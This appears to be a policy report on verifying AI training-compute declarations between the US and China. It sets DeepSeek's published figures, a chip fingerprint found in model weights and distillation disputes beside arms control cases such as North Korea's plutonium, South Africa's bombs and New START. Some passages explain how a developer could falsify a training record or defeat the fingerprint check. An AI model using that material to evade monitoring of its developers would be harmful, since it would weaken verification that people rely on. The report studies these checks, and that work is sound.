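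This problem is severe for training records. A signed summary proves little, though it also reveals little. The data manifest, hyperparameters and checkpoints would prove much more, but they contain most of what a rival would need to copy the model. Daley applies the tradeoff to an imagined US–China agreement on declaring large training runs. To confirm a declared total, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, the links between chips and the traffic across them. The answers could also reveal how fast the other state can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

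Even bare totals, if there are enough of them, can reveal facts such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. The prover also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data the verifier has kept. Better analysis catches more cheating, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach, because it gives the prover more reason to withhold data and the verifier then asks for more.

The technology affects how bad the conflict is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) studies how the mix of civilian and military uses shapes arms control. Daley takes from it the questions of how easily an outsider can distinguish the forbidden activity and how deeply that activity is embedded in ordinary industry. An outsider can see a large training cluster fairly easily but cannot easily tell what it is computing, and the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency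 on the same day.

### Whether a deal needs trust

Some American strategists think that no amount of monitoring would be enough. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to change it. Chinese strategists are also generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power, according to Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century left officials wary of deals that could fix China in second place. According to the same article, some in China also fear that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain China's technology.

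Coe and Vaynman's model gives a reason to doubt Trachtenberg's conclusion. If monitoring were good enough and did not harm security, a state could make an agreement even with a rival that wanted to overturn the existing order. Such a rival would be more tempted to cheat, but the state would see the cheating and could respond as it would have without an agreement. The pessimists have a stronger case if a lead in AI could become permanent. Daley accepts that the leader in such a race would have little reason to take part in monitoring.

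In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes nearly the opposite view from Trachtenberg. Dong thinks states should not wait to rebuild trust before they cooperate, since Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without it. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and AI systems to keep tamper-evident records that are not held by the developer alone. The checks would have to be designed on the assumption that states will try to evade them.

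Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise proposes a pact that does not depend on trust. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in automated AI research, that would oblige them to slow down. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and argues that the pact should make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

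A domestic check on AI developers may do little between rival states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the company he leads, to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Wagman objects that this solves the problem inside the laboratory but not the one between rivals. Beijing would have to trust people whom an American company had admitted, on American soil. Amodei himself treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step and verification as a serious obstacle to it.

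Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They think satellites and spies are of limited use here, because states have no reliable way to observe one another's computations in detail. That leaves checks that need the prover's cooperation, and these are subject to the transparency–security tradeoff.

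Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, hopes that software can ease this problem, because a program can be written to disclose only an agreed result, while inspectors remember what they see. Confidential computing, which shields data while a chip is processing it, already does something similar for business customers. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by a great power.

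Chinese and Western researchers are working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, but caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing. The engineering firm amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. The firm has an obvious interest in the field, and one rack is far smaller than a national inventory. Replacing trust with verification is still at the research stage, though it might succeed.

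Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Economic pressure could persuade a reluctant government to negotiate, and it would increase the penalty for being caught cheating, but it would not make getting caught more likely. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent, the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain to deter cheating, which is hard to arrange against an economy as large as China's without severely damaging one's own. And if relief from the pressure depends on a clean record, a government has one more reason to forge one.

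Others would do without verification for now. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the dialogue and incident channel announced in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. A false report would do less harm under such arrangements because neither side would have given up a capability in reliance on it.

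On this evidence, a compute treaty isn't possible for now because neither state has a tested way to detect the other's cheating without also learning its secrets. Distrust between the states wouldn't be enough on its own to rule out a treaty.

### Open courts, a free press and reputation

Treating all governments alike may seem wrong, because a government should find it harder to hide a breach it ordered if its country is open. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue a developer, newspapers can print the complaint and a Chinese official can read it the same day. Suppose that, because of this openness, 70 per cent of state-backed cheats can produce a clean record, instead of 90 per cent. A rival that sees a clean record would then be 76 per cent confident that the developer complied, instead of 71 per cent.

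Openness does count for something, as the objection says, but it counts for least in national security matters. From 2006, a US court that sits in secret authorised the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public first saw one of the court's orders in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked it. The press took seven years to expose the programme's legal basis, while the hypothetical training run took 87 days. Daley notes that discovering a breach only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives a verifier information but no warning.

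A rival state also has to believe that a developer is being open before it gives the developer's records any weight. Dong writes that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge without outside verification.

A state that has kept its past agreements may deserve a starting belief of 85 per cent, instead of 70, that it is complying. Unlike openness, though, a good reputation doesn't make the state's latest record any harder to forge. If 90 per cent of cheats could produce a clean record, seeing one would raise that belief only from 85 to about 86 per cent. Reputation is also least reliable as a guarantee when a state has the most to gain from cheating, since a government might sacrifice it for one decisive advantage.

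Differences in openness can make a treaty harder to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman compare a country that has a free press and civilian-owned sites with one that controls its press and keeps such sites under the military. The open country loses little by admitting inspectors, while the closed one risks exposing much more, and its records also need more checking. If the open country asks for extra inspections to make up the difference, its rival will see terms that are unequal on paper, which Zhao says Chinese officials have learned to distrust.

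## How Chinese and American training claims have been received across the border

Readers in China and the United States already judge the other country's training records informally, though no treaty obliges either country to do so. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a model comparable to the best American ones, and said it cost under $6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day as startled investors sold its shares.

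### Checking the figures for V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia could legally sell the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to China until October 2023.

The parameters and tokens give

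6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours come to about 10^10 seconds of work by a single chip, so each chip must have sustained about 3.3×10^14 FLOP per second. Competent engineers can achieve that rate, which is a third of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its peak in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the run.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, and notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. Most of the gap in chip-hours comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta reported 11 times as many chip-hours for a similar amount of text.

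| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 9.7×10^24 FLOP |
| Declared chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | None in the account of the training setup |
| Implied FLOP per second per chip | 3.3×10^14 | 3.4×10^14 | Cannot be calculated |

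DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone can count the parameters and test how good the model is. In February 2025 it also released much of its training software, which let outside engineers measure how fast the code ran. But nobody outside the company can count the training tokens, so DeepSeek could have understated its figures, as the cheating developer does in the hypothetical treaty.

### Earlier runs and other chips

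DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, but many news stories treated it as the cost of developing the model. The omitted amount could be large. The declared run would have kept DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s busy for about 57 days, so the same cluster could do more than six times as much computing in a full year. The company also had access to other machines, since High-Flyer had bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the export rules, according to *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled Nvidia chips*.

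The arithmetic in a training report cannot show which chips the developer used. An H100 calculates as fast as an H800, so a developer that secretly used H100s could write "H800" and the figures would still be consistent. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but he offered no documents. A State Department official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had used shell companies to get around US export controls and had obtained H100s after the ban. Nvidia, which had sold the chips and had its own reasons to deny a breach, replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

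Documents from Congress helped DeepSeek's case more than they hurt it. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote to the commerce secretary about records he had obtained of Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quotes the letter's reference to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had helped a Chinese rival, but the records fit DeepSeek's statement about which chips it used. They may not be fully independent evidence, however, because the V3 report contains almost the same phrase, and Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's description of its own work.

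DeepSeek disclosed a little more in a paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025. It said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model. This confirmed that the declared H800s were not DeepSeek's whole stock, though it didn't contradict the V3 report, which covered only the official run.

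### Blackwell and the newer models

The dispute over V4, the next generation, concerns Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which companies need a US licence to ship to China. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, dismantled them after inspection and shipped them to China for DeepSeek (summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea "far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

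Two months later, a senior Trump administration official made a more specific claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of the chips. The official would not say how the government knew, and neither side offered evidence that outsiders could test. DeepSeek again did not respond, and China's embassy in Washington criticised American policy, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

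DeepSeek's training record for V4, released in April, is less complete than its record for V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists parameters, tokens, batch sizes and learning rates but not chip-hours, so readers can no longer check an estimate of total compute based on parameters and tokens against one based on chip-hours. The estimate from parameters and tokens puts V4-Pro, the larger model, at 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the European threshold of 10^25. It excludes attention and all computation after the main run, so including them could put the model above the threshold.

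The V4 report also describes testing one piece of communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that DeepSeek has not disclosed using Huawei chips for training, although the press has widely reported that it used them.

In November 2026 Will DePue of Unemployment Labs, a research group, published evidence drawn from models' weights. The weights start as random numbers, which software generates from a short value called a seed. A chip divides this work among its cores, so the same seed gives a different pattern on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the pattern. The group's paper, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*,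 describes a search through about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduce the traces.

V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched one with 152. DePue expected the best accidental match in so large a search to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Matches this strong could hardly be luck, but the method could still be flawed, so DePue tested it on 24 models whose developers had named their chips. It agreed with the developers in all 24 cases. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent, but it also means that outside evidence supported the developers' claims about their hardware.

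V3 was one of the older models that matched Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. That is consistent with DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s but does not prove it, because H100s and H200s leave the same fingerprint. DePue also calculated that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek declared, but this is weak additional evidence because he started from DeepSeek's own token count.

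The V4 finding identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers, and a developer could in principle start a model on one machine and train it on another. It also doesn't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company can rent Blackwells in Malaysia over the internet, and American officials feared that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy them through overseas subsidiaries, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026). There is still no public evidence for the official's claim about Inner Mongolia.

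DePue used to work at DeepSeek's competitor OpenAI, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*. But a Chinese engineer who distrusts him can download the same weights and repeat the search, which is probably why his report persuaded people whom the earlier leaks had not. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called his report strong evidence. Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips reached China in large quantities, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) in *No Red Flags*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about smuggling in early December, and Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) presented his testimony as an admission.

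The method may work less well next time, because a developer that has read DePue's report can generate its starting numbers on a permitted chip or keep the weights private. DeepSeek has set conditions under which it would restrict the release of its most capable models' weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek cites safety, but withholding weights would also prevent this kind of check. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters in total, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), but that figure alone isn't enough to estimate compute.

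### Training on a rival's answers

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means using an established model to teach a new one. The new model may imitate the older model's answers, or the older model may grade the new one's. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, in Arab News, 2026) describes the second method. The dispute is about using a competitor's model against its terms of service. Developers routinely distill their own models, and DeepSeek states that it used an R1 model to teach V3.

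Soon after the release of DeepSeek's V3, users found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains so much ChatGPT text that a model trained without distillation might do the same. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence.

In the published peer-review file for the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees, in answer to their questions, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he found the denial convincing, though nobody could be completely sure. He based this partly on other laboratories' results,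 which suggested that reinforcement learning could produce similar reasoning without OpenAI's answers. Those experiments showed that DeepSeek's account was possible, but not how DeepSeek had trained R1.

The accusations became more detailed in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. If each of those contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 3×10^8 tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the text in V3's main run. No check of training compute would detect so little data, and a manifest could omit it without looking incomplete. The V4 report says that engineers filtered mass-produced machine text out of the web data, but that filter does not apply to answers that a developer collects through accounts.

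Anthropic's evidence came from its own account logs, so the accusation has the same weakness as the denial. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Washington was still willing to act on such complaints. China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reports that Michael Kratsios announced what he called the first formal government response to them that spring. Independent opinion has been more cautious. In July, experts told TechCrunch that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not become so good by exploiting Anthropic's Fable.

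### Chinese doubts about American claims

Chinese officials have rarely disputed specific American training figures in public, partly because American developers publish so few. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also keeps its leading models' weights private, so a Chinese analyst cannot search them for a fingerprint as DePue did with V4. Chinese scepticism therefore tends to be about the developers' interests or American hardware. Dong, for example, objected to evaluations built on American companies' closed models, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors in its chips.

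Llama 3.1 is an exception because Meta published both its weights and its training figures. Chinese readers can run the same check on it that Americans ran on DeepSeek's V3, and the result likewise shows that the figures are plausible without proving them. Meta's 2024 paper on the model did not mention LibGen, a library of pirated books, but court documents unsealed in January 2025, in a lawsuit brought by authors, showed that Meta had used it. Those documents were available to readers in China as well as the United States. No comparable lawsuit has made DeepSeek's internal records public.

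In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A user found an identifier that pointed to Kimi, and a Moonshot employee said publicly that Composer's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, matched Kimi's. Cursor then confirmed the origin and said it should have disclosed it from the start. Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial partner. Cursor added that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model. Outsiders had traced the model to Kimi using evidence in the product, but Cursor's statement was their only evidence for the compute share.

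## What state declarations were worth in arms control

DeepSeek and Meta published their training figures voluntarily, and foreigners who doubted the figures had no agreed way to check them. Arms control treaties have obliged states to declare their weapons or nuclear material, and some gave other parties the right to inspect. The value of these declarations depended mainly on what outsiders could measure.

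### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The barred members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that North Korea joined in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late.

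In May 1992 North Korea declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. Its officials said technicians had extracted it from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, in a single operation in spring 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) describes how the IAEA tested this account. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from extracting it. They also took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium.

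The wipes allowed the IAEA to date the work. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, so newly purified plutonium starts with almost none. If t is the number of years since extraction, then

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

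The formula ignores the decay of americium, which is much slower. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had extracted plutonium only in 1990, all the wipes should have given that date. Instead they pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Two other measurements contradicted the declaration. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same share, but these samples didn't match. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a colleague of Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, recalled that Blix compared them to two gloves that don't fit. The fuel had also spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher power, than North Korea had declared, which implied more plutonium.

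North Korea replied that waste from a small extraction in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those from the glove boxes. The measurements still couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. It was a few tens of grams at most if it came from an older research reactor, but could be several kilograms, enough for a bomb, if it came from the Yongbyon reactor.

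More waste samples might have settled the matter. American satellite photographs showed two probable waste sites that North Korea had not declared and had tried to disguise. At one, workers had piled earth around a two-storey building so that it looked like it had only one storey. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992 without seeing the lower level. North Korea refused to let them return, objecting that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

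On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which the IAEA can do when a state's routine information is inadequate. The agency's board backed him and gave North Korea a month to allow it. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which only invited it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but a year later it emptied the reactor so quickly and in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history.

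In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors and supplies of oil in return for North Korea freezing its nuclear programme. The deal put off inspection of the waste sites for at least five years. In Fischer's view, Washington had decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, as long as the country made no more. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

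The IAEA had found the first inconsistencies within about three months of the declaration. It never obtained the access it needed to resolve them.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October, including hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear devices and taken them apart before the inspectors arrived.

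Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates it into a product with more uranium-235, for reactors or bombs, and a leftover with less, called tails. The amount of uranium-235 that enters the plant has to equal the total in the product, the tails and any losses. Inspectors calculated this balance from records going back to the 1970s and checked it against electricity use and samples of the uranium.

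South Africa's uranium balance did not add up, and officials explained that managers had never measured the tails carefully because they were worth so little. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) nevertheless reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Inspectors had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. South Africa had dug two shafts at the site for nuclear tests but had never carried one out.

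President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme six months later, on 24 March 1993. His government had finished destroying most of the weapons documents the day before. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, said in another interview published by PNNL that the agency would otherwise have had to raise the matter, because South Africa had made far more enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. He said this with hindsight, and the 1992 report contains no such warning. The declaration apparently described the uranium accurately but omitted its purpose.

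After the disclosure, inspectors went through many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), these records explained much of the missing uranium-235, and the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Inspectors also traced the weapon-grade uranium to the arms company that built the bombs and back again, and compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books for each device. Nobody had recorded some details, such as how workers dismantled the first device or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experiments.

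Kelley (2020), the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the bomb designs, considers South Africa's declarations confirmed in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that studies verification, calls South Africa the only practical experience of checking how much material an enrichment programme produced while outside international inspection. The IAEA has since lost most of its files on the team's visits, and in 2009 a clerk destroyed some that had resurfaced.

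South Africa was unusually willing to help inspectors check its declaration. It expected an elected government to take over soon, wanted a clean record and let inspectors go wherever they asked. Its plant records covered 15 years and had to agree with the uranium in storage, so they were much harder to falsify convincingly than a training summary like the one in the invented treaty, where the developer had to change only two figures.

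### Reading a reactor's past from its graphite

A group that knows a plant well could still invent a consistent history for it. In *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), the physicist Steve Fetter pointed out that ink and fibres can at least expose forgeries in old paper records, whereas someone could alter computer files easily and without detection. He proposed measuring the plant itself.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Other neutrons strike the permanent parts of the core, such as its graphite blocks, which contain traces of calcium and nickel. A calcium-40 atom that absorbs a neutron becomes calcium-41, which is very rare in nature and has a half-life of about 100,000 years. For most reactors, the share of calcium converted is close to

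calcium-41 ÷ original calcium-40 ≈ σ × Φ

Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre over the reactor's life. σ is the target area that a calcium atom presents to a neutron, about 4×10^-25 square centimetres. After several decades Φ might be 10^22, so about 0.4 per cent of the calcium would have changed. If the operator had declared only half the true number of neutrons, the inspectors would expect 0.2 per cent.

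Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points in the core and use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it had made. Laboratories can measure the samples to within a few per cent, but Fetter put the overall error at about 10 per cent because of uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation. An error of that size is 3 kilograms for a country that made 30 kilograms of plutonium, which is less than a bomb's worth, but if the country made 100 tonnes, roughly the American total, the error is 10 tonnes, enough for about 2,000 bombs. Inspectors would also have trouble telling whether a reactor had made plutonium or tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, because the same reactor can make either.

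Declarations of enriched uranium are harder to check. A tonne of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from making either 5.5 kilograms of bomb material or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Fetter found that the ratio of uranium-235 to the rarer isotope uranium-234 is 10 to 12 per cent higher in tails from bomb material than in tails from reactor fuel. But the natural amount of uranium-234 varies by more than 10 per cent between ores, so inspectors also need a sample of the original uranium or of the product. A state could hide the incriminating tails, but the United States would have had to hide 100,000 tons of them to conceal a tenth of its bomb uranium production.

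Researchers are still developing these methods. *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste* (Jung, 2026) presents a statistical technique that uses the waste left after plutonium extraction to work out how a reactor was run. Inspectors wanted to sample such waste at North Korea's two hidden sites.

### Biological weapons declarations without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

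In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but had no right to visit it. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a member to complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual declarations about their high-security laboratories and any unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part without revealing its biological weapons programme. Its laboratories could have had lawful purposes, since vaccine research uses much of the same equipment, and nobody could take samples to check. An honest state and a cheating one could file almost the same form, so the form was almost no evidence either way.

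Other evidence exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Russia promised to let American and British experts visit but never opened its main military laboratories to them.

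Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that it thought would expose commercial and defence secrets without detecting violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) identifies only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control since the Second World War that required verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

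### Counting warheads under New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the NTI's *The End of New START*. The two countries regularly exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier.

Declarations under New START included the number of warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes inspections in which a team chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained obvious. One inspection could therefore prove a declared number false while revealing very little else.

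The treaty allowed each side ten inspections of this kind a year. Suppose a country put an extra warhead on one in ten of its missiles. If inspectors checked one missile at random each time, their chance of finding at least one missile with an extra warhead would be about 65 per cent in a year (1 − 0.9^10) and about 96 per cent over three years. A total for the whole country would have been much harder to check, because inspectors would have had to count every missile at once.

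By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START. All the inspections took place before March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from returning, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he said Russia would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks.

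Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own in return. American officials saw no large breach after that, but they could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, and thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly for parts of 2024. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that this judgement relied on national technical means, the satellites and other methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. After the inspections ended, the Americans could still watch for a large build-up but could no longer check small numbers.

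New START expired on 5 February 2026. *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that President Trump called for a better treaty that day, but that no negotiations were under way. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement is a much weaker commitment than a limit with inspections.

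### Claims that an outsider could measure

| | What the state declared | What outsiders could check | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | About 100 grams of plutonium from one operation in 1990 | Isotopes in plutonium, waste and glove boxes | At least three operations; total unknown | Refused inspection, a freeze, then a nuclear test in 2006 |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | A stock of enriched uranium; later, six dismantled bombs | Operating records, uranium samples, surviving parts | Consistent with the declaration, within the errors | The IAEA accepted it |
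| Soviet Union, 1987 onwards | Laboratories and outbreaks, but no weapons programme | Almost nothing on site | Nothing until a defector spoke | Partial admission in 1992; no regular inspections |
| Russia, 2011–23 | Warheads on each missile | Warheads on missiles the inspectors chose | No known large breach | Russia's suspension; expiry in 2026 |

A declaration was more useful as evidence when it made a specific claim that the other side could check by measurement. North Korea's claim about a single operation in 1990 was specific enough for dust to disprove it. If North Korea had declared only that its programme was peaceful, the same dust would have aroused suspicion without contradicting the declaration.

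For AI, a promise that no training run has exceeded 10^26 FLOP resembles the Soviet returns. A statement that 20,000 chips with listed serial numbers were used for one run from 3 March to 29 May would be closer to New START, if inspectors could visit on a day of their choice. A state afraid of revealing too much could hand over the list encrypted and reveal a few entries at a time, as researchers have proposed for lists of warheads.

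Measurements were less reliable for finding what a state had left out of its declaration. Inspectors visited South Africa's test site without learning about the bombs, and they needed American satellite images to find the probable waste sites in North Korea. Inspectors would have the same problem finding a hidden data centre.

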